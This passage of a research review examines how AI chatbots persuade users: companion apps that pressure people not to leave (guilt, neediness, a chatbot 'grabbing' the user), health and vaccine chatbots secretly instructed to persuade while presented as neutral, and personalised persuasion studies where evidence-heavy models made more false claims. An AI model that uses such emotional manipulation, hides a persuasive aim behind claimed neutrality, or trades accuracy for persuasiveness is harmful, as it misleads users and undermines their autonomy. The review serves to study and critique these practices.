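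They collected 200 replies from each app. Emotional pressure appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, designed for wellness and mental health, never used it. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back.

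The paper's abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some may have had clingy or possessive personalities. The audit therefore shows the replies a user is likely to get, but not that the companies planned them. Flourish had different incentives because it carried no advertisements and sold no premium add-ons. Its results show that a companion chatbot can let users leave, but one wellness app is not enough to show which part of its design made the difference.

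The pressure also arises only if people say goodbye. Across three collections of chatbot conversations, De Freitas and colleagues found that between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell. Longer conversations were more likely to include one, so the users who spend the most time with a companion are probably the most exposed to the pressure.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones taken from the audit. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange on a fictional company's app and said, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines results from both experiments.

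| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says "you're not going" | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
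| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, appears to refer to the number of messages. The most effective reply kept people in the chat 82 seconds longer. It worked just as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so its effect did not depend on people having grown attached to Jessie.

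The promise of "one more thing" kept people talking by making them curious, while the other replies tended to make them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that users repeated that they were leaving in three-quarters of them. More than four in ten replied politely, even to the chatbot that had grabbed them. One told it "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Politeness probably explains part of the effect, because the neutral reply closed the conversation, whereas most of the others asked a question or promised something.

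The needy and coercive replies made people more likely to say they would leave the app, criticise it to others and hold the company legally responsible. The promise of "one more thing" had no detectable effect on any of these, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. It was also the tactic that worked best, so a company that cared only about keeping users would have little reason to avoid it. People were stating their intentions about a fictional app, and actual users might leave sooner or put up with more.

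These studies all measured whether people stayed in the chat, not whether they changed a health choice. Sending three more messages to find out what a chatbot was about to tell her doesn't mean someone has changed her mind about a treatment. Guilt explained none of the extra engagement in the Jessie experiment, but it could still have an effect in Reply C, which used a patient's family to make her feel guilty. The participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes, whereas a patient has known her family for years and could feel much guiltier about them.

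### Empathy in health chatbots

The earliest of these experiments dates from before chatbots ran on large language models. In *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot*, Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues (2023) studied 196 Dutch-speaking Belgian adults in May and June 2021 who had not yet been vaccinated against COVID-19. The participants spent a few minutes asking questions of VaccinChat, which matched each question to an answer its developers had written in advance.

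About half of the participants saw an extra phrase in many of the answers. Some phrases expressed empathy, such as "I understand your concern", and others stressed that vaccination "remains entirely your own choice". The researchers expected the phrases to make people feel freer and less pushed, but on average they did not. Those who saw them rated their sense of being understood and free to choose at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.0 among those who did not. They were also slightly less willing to use the chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance.

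When the chatbot replied to roughly one question in eight that it did not understand, the phrases lowered people's rating by about 0.4 points. This is plausible, since a chatbot that says "I understand your concern" and then "I don't understand" contradicts itself. But only 44 of the 196 participants ever saw the "I don't understand" message, so the finding depends on few people. The effect on their intention to get vaccinated was marginal, at about a twentieth of a point on a scale from −5 to 5.

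VaccinChat answered correctly only about half the time. Openly admitting that it had not understood a question changed the effect of its sympathetic phrases, but its overall accuracy and its share of irrelevant answers did not. Current language models rarely make such admissions and usually give a fluent answer instead, so users have less reason to discount the models' expressions of sympathy.

In *Health Inquiry with AI*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether people say more to an empathetic chatbot. Their 48 participants in mainland China read illustrated scenarios about a general health problem, an embarrassing one, or a mental health problem. They then played the character and discussed the problem with a chatbot that expressed empathy in words, visually, both ways or not at all.

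Empathetic words made people's messages five or six Chinese characters longer, but did not significantly change how often people asked questions, voiced worries, stated their own beliefs or volunteered information. The researchers suspect that some of the extra text was politeness, which would fit the courteous goodbyes to Jessie. The topic mattered more. People asked the most questions about the embarrassing problem, and expressed the most worry and volunteered the most information about the mental health one.

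This is somewhat relevant to personalisation, because a chatbot often learns about a patient's faith or fears when she volunteers them. The study found no evidence that a sympathetic tone draws out such details, but with only 48 participants it could have missed a modest effect. The participants were also speaking for a character in a story, so they had few secrets of their own to reveal and no beliefs that would affect a real treatment.

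*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 Americans who had at some point found a chatbot empathetic. Most did not believe that AI could share their feelings or care about them as a person would. They still told chatbots highly sensitive things, because the replies were useful and showed a detailed understanding of their situation. The interviews suggest that having a real problem and getting help with it prompts more disclosure than sympathetic phrases do, but they cannot show what the same people would have told a blunter chatbot.

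### Why friendliness helps in one study and backfires in another

People trusted the chatty Aida, but VaccinChat's kind phrases had no benefit on average and sometimes backfired. In a trial with parents, a conversational style also made a vaccine chatbot less effective. The results for Aida and VaccinChat most likely differed because people could see VaccinChat fail, while Aida's script ran smoothly and people could not see its errors unless they checked. If this is right, friendliness reduces doubt most when a chatbot's mistakes are hard to notice, which is also when patients most need to doubt it.

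The kind of friendliness also varied between studies. Aida made small talk without claiming to feel anything. In an online experiment by Jee Won Kim, a health chatbot that expressed emotional empathy seemed less authentic to users, which made them less satisfied and less willing to use it again. The people Cao and colleagues interviewed made a similar distinction. They welcomed a chatbot that understands a problem, but most thought it impossible for one to share their feelings.

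An older experiment by Bingjie Liu and Sundar, described by Trzebiński and colleagues, suggests the opposite. People read a conversation with a health chatbot, which seemed less eerie when it said it was sorry about the user's problem but more eerie when it said it understood the user's feelings. That was in 2018, when few people had used a chatbot that could plausibly understand much. A chatbot's claim to understand feelings may sound less strange now, though no one appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model.

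Users also disagree about what counts as empathy. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot. A model judge scored one version as clearly less empathetic than the others, but some participants rated it the most empathetic. Designers who add caring phrases cannot assume that people will notice them, or that they will only affect people who do.

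Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Trust, liking and perceived persuasiveness are impressions of the chatbot, and they seem to change more easily than decisions do. Wei and colleagues cite two experiments in which chatbots used emotional language or different personalities to ask for charitable donations. The chatbots' style changed how much people trusted them and how empathetic people felt, but had no consistent effect on whether people donated. The Collins experiment found a similar gap between trust and intention.

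Averages can also hide effects on the people who matter most. VaccinChat's phrases appeared harmless across the whole sample, and the researchers found the problem only when they looked separately at the conversations that had gone badly. Most of these studies used healthy volunteers discussing an invented illness, an everyday opinion or nothing in particular. A patient who is alone and frightened might respond quite differently to the same kind words, and a trial with few such patients could miss the effect.

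## Vaccine chatbots tested on parents

Three large trials have tested chatbots on parents who were deciding whether to vaccinate a child against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. In China, nearly four times as many parents vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment when they had access to a chatbot. In the other two trials, run mostly in the United States and Britain, chatbots made parents more willing to vaccinate, but an official leaflet did about as well. None of the chatbots used religious framing.

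### A chatbot against an official leaflet

Neil Sehgal and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania recruited 1,297 parents online in the United States, Britain and Canada between March and May 2025. Each had a child who was old enough for the vaccine but, as far as the parent knew, had not received it. The results appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in June 2026.

The researchers randomly divided the parents into four groups. One group received no message. Another had at least three minutes to read about 600 words from their own country's health agency ("the leaflet"). The other two groups spent at least three minutes talking to GPT-4o. One version wrote in the model's usual style, and the other was more conversational and kept its replies to three sentences. The researchers instructed both versions to persuade the parent and gave them the reason for hesitating that the parent had rated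 most important in an earlier survey.

Parents then rated how likely they were to vaccinate the child within 12 months, from 0 to 100. Their average before the experiment was 27. The table compares each group with the parents who received no message, using the published results reported in ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026). The immediate figure for the default chatbot was converted from a standardised effect.

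| | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | +13.5 points | Still ahead | +5.9 points |
| Default chatbot | About +12 points | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Conversational chatbot | +8.4 points | Slightly ahead | No clear difference |

These immediate effects are large, well above the 1.45 points that Francis Collins's faith added to his endorsement on a similar scale. But the leaflet clearly outperformed the conversational chatbot and did at least as well as the default one.

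The chatbots' effects may not have faded any faster than the leaflet's. After 15 days, the leaflet and the conversational chatbot had each kept about a third of their initial standardised effect, though the leaflet's initial effect was larger. An earlier analysis of only the 930 parents who finished the first session found smaller immediate gains of 10.3 points for the default chatbot and 7.1 for the conversational one. In that analysis, neither chatbot was clearly better than no message after 15 days, so the published 15-day result for the conversational chatbot is fragile.

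By day 45, the default chatbot's estimated advantage in the earlier analysis was 3.9 points, with a confidence interval from roughly −1 to 9. The true effect could therefore be zero or as large as the leaflet's, so this result does not show that the conversation had no lasting effect.

That analysis also compared the 403 of the 930 parents who described themselves as at least moderately religious with the rest. The default chatbot raised intention by about 15 points among the more religious parents and 7 among the less religious, while the leaflet raised it by about 10 and 14 points respectively. Chance is a likely explanation for this pattern, so it is weak evidence that conversation suits religious parents better. The researchers checked 15 characteristics in this way, the result was borderline, and the conversational chatbot showed no such pattern.

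A second, much larger trial reached a similar result. For *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, Xu and colleagues recruited 7,368 Americans in October 2025. Participants had either unvaccinated children or no children yet, and all had rated their intention to vaccinate below 75 out of 100. Some talked to GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to persuade them to vaccinate, some received a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the rest talked to the model about something else.

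Compared with the unrelated conversation, the persuasive one raised intention by 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 for daughters, and the brochure raised it by 8.0 and 5.5. The chatbot's small lead over the brochure could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27 for sons and 0.12 for daughters).

The averages may hide differences in how individuals responded. Increases of more than 30 points were significantly more common after the conversation than after the brochure. If parents act only after a large change of mind, a chatbot could lead to more vaccinations than a brochure with the same average effect. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and they did not report whether anyone was vaccinated. The decision was hypothetical for participants without children.

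### Two weeks of access in Chinese schools

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, measured what parents did in a trial in Shanghai and in urban and rural parts of Anhui Province in early 2024. The analysis included 2,671 parents of girls, mostly aged 12 to 15, in 180 middle school classes. Parents in half the classes had access to a chatbot for two weeks. The others received usual care, meaning any local promotion of the vaccine already under way.

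The researchers built the chatbot on GPT-4 and connected it to a database of information from Chinese health authorities. Public health experts had checked this information. Parents could choose between an "expert", who gave detailed answers with references, and a warmer "nurse". Parents asked most often about safety and side effects.

The main outcome combined girls who had received the vaccine with girls whose parents had booked an appointment.

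| | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual care (1,377 parents) | Difference | Parents offered the chatbot per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated or booked | 92 (7.1%) | 25 (1.8%) | 5.3 points | 19 |
| Vaccinated | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 1.2 points | 81 |
| Asked a health professional about the vaccine | 635 (49.1%) | 242 (17.6%) | 31.5 points | 3 |

The last column is 1 divided by the difference. For the main outcome, 1 / 0.053 is about 19, so a health service would have to offer the chatbot to about 19 parents for one more to vaccinate or book. A simple confidence interval runs from about 15 to 27 parents, and would be somewhat wider if it allowed for similarities between parents in the same class. About 19% of each group dropped out. If none of those parents vaccinated or booked, the number needed would rise from 19 to 23.

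Most of the 92 successes were appointments reported by parents, while official records confirmed the vaccinations. Some appointments may never have led to an injection. Parents preferred an imported vaccine that protects against nine types of the virus, but it was in short supply and the wait was often six months or more. The trial ended after two weeks, so the number of girls who eventually received the vaccine because of it could be well above or below the 17 on record.

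### What parents say and what they do

The Chinese chatbot changed parents' actions without making more of them willing to vaccinate. The share of parents in the chatbot group who said they were willing to have their daughters vaccinated went from 74% before the trial to 71% afterwards, and it fell by a similar amount in the usual care group. The chatbot group's scores on a ten-point test of knowledge about HPV improved by 0.7 points more than the usual care group's, but their confidence in the vaccine did not rise significantly more.

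Sehgal's trial found the opposite pattern, with higher intention to vaccinate but no detectable increase in vaccination after 15 or 45 days. The researchers also showed American parents a link for booking a vaccination at a pharmacy. Clicking it was much easier than getting a vaccination, but at most about 2% of any group did so.

Most of the Chinese parents were already willing to vaccinate but had not acted, so a prompt, a price or an answer to a practical question might have been enough. Most parents in Sehgal's study did not intend to vaccinate, and a chatbot that moved them from 27 to 39 out of 100 would still leave most of them some way from making an appointment.

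The lack of extra vaccinations in Sehgal's trial is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In the earlier analysis, only 671 parents, split across four groups, remained after 45 days. Reported vaccination was 1 to 3 percentage points higher in the three groups that received a message than in the group that received none, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points. Hou and colleagues found a difference of 1.2 points in confirmed vaccinations, and Sehgal's trial was too small to detect an effect of that size.

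Vaccination also takes time and effort that a conversation cannot remove. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) suggests that 45 days may have been too short, and that parents may have lacked time, money or access to a paediatrician. A longer study offers some support. *A Multimethod Evaluation to Assess Feasibility, Acceptability, and Preliminary Efficacy of HPVVaxFacts* tested a web app that tailored information to each parent. After twelve months, 13 of 27 children whose parents had used the app had started the vaccine, compared with 5 of 30 whose parents had received nutrition information. The app was not a chatbot, and 57 children are too few for a reliable estimate.

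Longer chatbot trials are difficult to run. *Designing for Adolescent Voice in Health Decisions* (2026) describes a plan to recruit 875 parent-adolescent pairs for a trial of an animated conversational character, but reports on 21 pairs. A main outcome of the planned trial was vaccination within 16 months.

### Why the trials disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared its chatbot with. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior researcher on Sehgal's trial, told Penn Engineering that comparing a chatbot with nothing "isn't really a fair test". His team's chatbots also looked effective when compared with no message. The Chinese trial had no group that received a leaflet, so it cannot show that parents needed a chatbot rather than a leaflet.

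The study also cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of the reminders. Coordinators sent the link to parents in the chatbot group every four days, and the usual care group received no equivalent messages. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that these reminders may have kept the vaccine in parents' minds.

The most natural reading of the team's figures is that the reminders, or simply taking part, produced some of the effect. The team found records of a real conversation for 1,051 of the 1,294 parents, and 69 of those parents (6.6%) vaccinated or booked. By subtraction, so did 23 of the other 243 (9.5%). If the conversations had produced the whole effect, the rate among parents who never had one should have been closer to the usual care group's 1.8%. Some of the 243 may have used the chatbot under details that the researchers could not match, or another family member may have used it.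 The difference between 6.6% and 9.5% could also be chance.

Exposure time explains less than one might expect. Chinese parents had two weeks of access rather than three minutes, but they typically logged in once, and a typical session lasted 2.9 minutes. They could return, and were sent reminders, over the two weeks.

Time matters more for the comparison with leaflets. Sehgal's team kept the leaflet on screen for at least three minutes, and parents spent an average of just under four minutes on it, compared with just over five on the default chatbot. Sehgal is unsure whether all hesitant parents would choose to spend three minutes on an official web page, so the trial may have made the leaflet look more effective than it would be in practice. The chatbot's real advantage may be that people are willing to keep talking to it, which a trial removes if it forces everyone to read. But if the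 trial lets the times differ, it cannot show whether conversation works better than reading for the same length of time.

The Chinese result also depends on its setting. Parents there paid for the vaccine, at about $48 a dose for the Chinese versions and $183 for the imported one. Very few girls of this age had received it, which left many willing parents for a chatbot to prompt. According to *Effectiveness of information interventions in reducing HPV vaccine hesitancy* (2026), China announced in September 2025 that it would add HPV vaccination to its national immunisation programme. A free vaccine could make a chatbot's prompt more effective by removing the cost, or less useful because schools and clinics would arrange the vaccination anyway.

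University of Maryland researchers plan two trials that could settle some of these questions. According to Maryland Today's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence*, they will first compare a chatbot with a CDC pamphlet in an online sample of parents, then test the chatbot in Baltimore clinics, where parents could act on what they learn.

### Which kinds of conversation went with higher intention

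Sehgal's team also used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to score how much the chatbots used 23 persuasion strategies in each of 449 conversations. The strategies included correcting a misconception, telling a personal story and suggesting that the parent consult a doctor she trusts. The model also scored techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. One technique is affirmation, such as telling a parent that she clearly cares about doing the right thing.

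After adjusting for the parent's starting point, intention to vaccinate was about 10 points higher for each step up a four-step scale of affirmation. Intention was also higher when conversations leaned towards trusted experts and other resources than when they leaned towards evidence. A developer might conclude that a chatbot should praise parents more and cite fewer studies.

The data do not justify that advice, because the parent's attitude also affects how the chatbot replies. A mother who is warming to the vaccine says things that are easy to affirm, and when she asks where to get it, the chatbot mentions her doctor. A mother who distrusts the vaccine keeps raising side effects, so the chatbot gives her more evidence. The same correlations would appear even if the chatbot's choice of strategy had no effect.

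The results also depend on the method of analysis. In one analysis, a group of strategies that included empathy was weakly associated with higher intention, while in another, empathy had one of the strongest negative associations. Personal stories had the largest positive association, although the chatbots rarely told any. The team also had not checked whether GPT-4o-mini's scores were accurate.

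The Chinese trial has a similar result for warmth. Among parents who used the nurse at least once, 9.6% vaccinated or booked, compared with 5.2% of those who used only the expert. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the nurse's simpler, more conversational language was more effective. But parents chose which one to talk to, and the nurse group included everyone who tried both. Parents curious enough to try both may already have been closer to booking.

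Of these trials, only Sehgal's randomly assigned parents to different chatbot styles, which is a better test of style, and it found no evidence that a conversational style works better. The conversational version raised intention to vaccinate by about 4 points less than the default one, a gap that could be due to chance. It also wrote fewer than half as many words, so parents received less information as well as a different tone.

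### Should parents know the chatbot's aim?

Sehgal's chatbots were instructed to persuade parents "very effectively" to have their child vaccinated. Parents did not see these instructions. Before the conversation, they read on screen that its purpose was to see how people and AI engage with complicated topics, and they were reminded that AI is "neutral and nonjudgmental".

The personalisation was only partly visible to parents. The chatbot opened by saying that parents have various worries about the vaccine, and its example was the worry this parent had rated highest the week before. The introductory screen said that the conversation would cover topics from the earlier survey, so an attentive parent could have made the connection. In one transcript the chatbot also referred to the many parents it had spoken with, as an experienced nurse might, which is a milder form of the problem with a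 chatbot that calls itself a fellow Christian.

One can reasonably argue that none of this did much harm. Health agencies recommend the vaccine, and their leaflets are meant to persuade too. The chatbots' claims were probably mostly true. Xu and colleagues had a separate model with web search check all 15,559 claims in the conversations from their own trial, and it rated 0.4% as medically inaccurate. An ethics board approved Sehgal's trial, and announcing the aim might have changed the answers the researchers wanted to measure.

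That last reason applies to an experiment but not to a product. Someone who reads a health agency's leaflet can see who wrote it and knows that the agency wants people to accept the vaccine. Someone who believes a chatbot is neutral will reasonably assume that it would have mentioned any serious drawback. If it has been instructed to persuade them, that assumption is unsafe, even when everything it writes is true. On Noggle's recent account, false neutrality could count as manipulation because it works by inducing a mistake. Susser and colleagues' definition would also require the chatbot to exploit a weakness, which is harder to show here.

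Disclosure matters more when a parent's reasons are not simply factual errors. The system prompt told the chatbots to correct inaccurate beliefs, and some of the parents' worries did rest on such beliefs. Parents rated side effects as the most important of the listed reasons, at 70 out of 100, but they also rated "it being a family decision" at 67 and their child not being sexually active at 64. A chatbot can respond to the last reason by explaining that the vaccine works best before any exposure to the virus, but it cannot show that a parent is mistaken to think the family should decide. For many religious parents, the concern about sex may also involve a moral view that statistics don't address.

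The Chinese parents had a better chance of recognising the chatbot's purpose because it dealt only with the HPV vaccine, it reached them through a study in their daughters' schools, and they had received a letter explaining the study. Their daughters had less say because the researchers did not communicate with them directly. The researchers acknowledge that this may have affected the girls' autonomy.

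Instructing a chatbot to persuade is easiest to defend for a recommended vaccine that also protects other people. It would be much harder to defend for the woman deciding about chemotherapy, who could reasonably refuse, and telling her about the instruction would not make it appropriate. For vaccines, a plain statement such as "this chatbot was built to encourage HPV vaccination" would be easy to add, but nobody knows how it would affect parents' decisions, because none of the three trials compared parents who knew the chatbot's instructions with parents who did not. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, telling people about the hidden sensors did not clearly reduce the chatbot's effect on their opinions.

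## Does knowing the user make a chatbot more persuasive?

Both versions of Sehgal's chatbot knew each parent's main worry about the HPV vaccine, so his trial can't show whether the knowledge made them more persuasive. In other experiments, chatbots received personal information about some people but not others. Most found that the information added little or nothing to the chatbots' persuasiveness, although the chatbots were often very persuasive.

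### Twenty minutes of personal advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this with everyday problems. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Participants chose health, careers or relationships, answered 16 questions about that subject, then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. For half of those who sought advice, the system prompt contained their answers, their demographic details and their scores on questionnaires about mood and well-being. For the other half, the model received only what they typed. A control group talked to GPT-4o about a hobby instead.

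Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice. The figure was 77.7% when the model had personal data and 73.6% when it did not, a difference of 4.1 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 8 points. At 4.1 points, a chatbot would need data on about 24 people (1 / 0.041) for one more of them to report following its advice.

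People may have overstated what they did. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed advice, although the model had no instructions to give any. Some may have tried an easy suggestion about their hobby, and others may have said yes to please the researchers. Possible overstatement casts more doubt on the 75.6% figure than on the effect of personal data, because people with and without personalised advice answered the same question.

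Among people whose conversations turned out to be about health, 73.0% said they had followed the advice, compared with 64.8% for careers and 70.5% for relationships. These rates come from a separate analysis and all fall below the overall figure, so they are useful only for comparing the three subjects. The 4-point effect of personal data is an average across all three.

People were not much more cautious when more was at stake. A model rated how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each conversation's main advice was, and people followed even the highest-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. The advice was safer than an ordinary chatbot's because a separate model screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

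Luettgau and colleagues think personal data helped the model fit its advice to each person's situation. Personalised conversations contained no more pieces of advice than the others, so quantity does not explain the difference. People who followed personalised advice also reported slightly more benefit from it than those who followed general advice. If this explanation is right, much of the 4-point gain may reflect more suitable advice rather than stronger pressure. For example, a chatbot that knows a patient works nights can suggest an exercise class she can attend. The trial would count her attendance the same way as a decision the chatbot had talked her into.

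The advice did not leave people feeling better than a chat about a hobby. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem scored lower on well-being than the control group, who had talked about a hobby, and by the follow-up the two groups were level. According to the paper's abstract, personalised advice led to higher well-being, but this compares it only with advice from the model without personal data. At follow-up, people who had received personalised advice scored almost exactly the same as the control group.

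Religious believers were more likely than other participants to follow the advice, as were younger people and experienced chatbot users. Believers may have raised problems that were easier to act on, or been more willing to report following advice. The result doesn't show whether they responded more to personalisation. But if the difference is real, believers may both be more likely to follow chatbots' advice and, as the surveys of Americans suggest, ask them for moral advice more often.

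### Five days with the same adviser

A chatbot can learn little about a user in one conversation. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. One group's chatbot kept no information from day to day. A second group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, much as a product with memory would. The third group's chatbot received a profile of each person, which a model had written from their answers to a long survey about life events, habits and personality.

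People in both personalised groups felt much more strongly than the control group that the chatbot knew them, but they felt no closer to it and found it no more competent or useful. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose over the five days in every group, so familiarity affected them more than personal data did.

On the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to act on the chatbot's advice than the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they have built up any rapport. This cannot fully explain the memory group's result, because its chatbot had nothing to remember yet. A simpler explanation, given in a footnote, is that only the personalised chatbots had instructions on how to tailor their replies, and these may have made the advice less welcome regardless of what the chatbot knew.

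Receptiveness rose faster in the group with survey profiles than in the control group. Akbulut and colleagues write that the survey-profile group caught up over time, but their estimates imply that only about half the gap had closed by the fifth day. The memory group did not clearly gain on the control group.

Memory may have affected how much people disclosed. The number of personal details they shared grew faster with the chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, although they did not rate those conversations as more intimate. Averaged over the five days, they made 3.3 disclosures, compared with 3.0 in the control group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. A health chatbot with memory might therefore collect more and more material for personalisation without patients noticing that they are disclosing more.

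The two trials' results conflict less than they seem to. Luettgau and colleagues gave the model people's own answers about the subject they had come to discuss. In the five-day study, the researchers assigned a new topic each day, so a general profile or a summary of the previous day's conversation was often less relevant. One team also asked people weeks later what they had done, while the other asked about their inclinations the same day. Neither trial dealt with a serious treatment decision.

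### Comparing like with like

To find out what personal information adds, researchers need to compare matched and generic messages from the same model, given the same instructions apart from the personal details. If a model writes the matched message and a person writes the generic one, the matched message may be more persuasive only because the model writes better appeals.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared AI with human writers, and personalised with generic messages, in one study. GPT-4.5 and human writers composed short social media posts asking for donations to six cancer research charities. For personalised posts, the model's instructions gave the reader's age group, sex and politics, and whether they were religious. The instructions for generic posts left these details out. American participants then divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves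 and the charities.

In the second of two experiments, with 642 people, each post written by the model received 13.3% of the bonus on average, compared with 10.5% for each post written by a person. Personalised posts received 13.7% and generic ones 11.1%. If the two advantages simply add up, the model's personalised posts would receive about 5 percentage points more than people's generic posts, and personalisation would account for only about half of that gap.

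In a well-known experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 argued about politics with people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports two comparisons with human persuaders from this experiment, one for GPT-4 with personal information and one for GPT-4 without it. An advantage over humans in the first comparison could come from the information, the model or both. Caffier and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment among studies in which personalised content beat generic content. Showing that would require comparing the two versions of GPT-4 with each other.

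*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence in favour of personalisation. In seven experiments with 1,788 people, early versions of ChatGPT wrote advertisements and appeals to suit particular personalities or moral outlooks. People responded significantly better to messages that matched them in 20 of 33 tests. Telling people that an AI had written the messages, or that it had tailored them to personality, made no clear difference.

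Most of these tests did not include a generic message. Participants might see one iPhone advertisement written for outgoing people and another written for reserved people, and say which they found more persuasive. If outgoing people preferred the first, that ad may have attracted them, or the second may have put them off. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these explanations.

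The paper's last experiment did compare matched and generic messages from the same model. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured and had ChatGPT write advertisements to suit each person's most distinctive trait. People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than those who first saw a generic one. For a pair of sneakers, tailoring made no clear difference. The match may not fully explain the Rome result, because in the examples the paper prints, all three tailored advertisements are longer than the generic one, which ends in a string of hashtags.

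The paper's introduction lists health messages among the areas where it replicates the effect, but its only health test found no significant effect. In that test, 192 people compared two ChatGPT-written appeals to exercise more, one for people who focus on achieving their hopes and the other for people who focus on preventing bad outcomes. Participants' outlook did not clearly predict which appeal they preferred (p = 0.125).

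The same people also read five speeches about climate change, each written to appeal to a different moral value. Those who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority rated the matching speech more highly. There was no such link for care or for purity, the value closest to religious ideas of sanctity. These mixed results are the paper's nearest evidence on religious framing.

#### When the chatbot has the wrong person in mind

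Caffier and colleagues also showed people posts written for someone very different. An older, religious, conservative man, for example, might see a post aimed at a young, non-religious, liberal woman. In their first experiment, with 658 people, mismatched posts reduced donations, while correctly personalised posts did no better than generic ones. In the second, mismatched posts raised about as much as generic ones (11.0% and 11.1% of the bonus).

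The evidence that mismatched posts are less persuasive than generic ones therefore comes more from people's ratings than from their donations. In both experiments, people rated the model's mismatched posts as less persuasive than its generic ones. In the second, the averages were 4.55 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale. Mismatched posts by human writers did not get lower ratings in this way, perhaps because they followed the profile less closely.

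The experiments cannot isolate the effect of a mistake about religion, because each mismatched post was also wrong about sex, politics and usually age. Participants also donated from a ten-cent bonus that the researchers gave them. Still, the ratings are a reason for developers not to have a health chatbot guess a user's faith from a name or phrasing. A patient who isn't religious may also take the medical content less seriously if the advice is written for a believer.

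### Facts moved opinions more than profiles did

The most precise estimate of how personal information affects persuasion comes from research on politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

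The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to give the model the person's starting opinion and their written explanation of it. They also fine-tuned models on earlier conversations that included this information and nine further details, such as age and political party. In the third method, a reward model used all the personal information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

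Chatbots that had personal information about the user moved opinion by an average of 0.43 points more (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) than the 8.5 points they achieved without it. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any of the experiments, and several other changes had larger effects.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |
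| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| A later version of GPT-4o with different training | 3.5 |

The third row compares an instruction to use evidence with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to use evidence made more checkable claims, and across the instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This may help explain why the official leaflet, which consisted mostly of relevant facts, did so well in Sehgal's trial.

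The researchers also tried moral reframing, which means arguing for a position using the listener's own moral values. It is the closest secular equivalent to the religious framing in Replies B and C, and it did worse than the basic instruction. Religious framing of a medical decision could still work better, because a patient's faith may directly affect her choice in a way that general moral values rarely affect views on a tax policy. But the result doesn't support the idea that appealing to someone's values makes a chatbot especially persuasive.

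The extra claims were less likely to be true. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because in a further test, telling a model to make information up increased its share of false claims but did not make it more persuasive.

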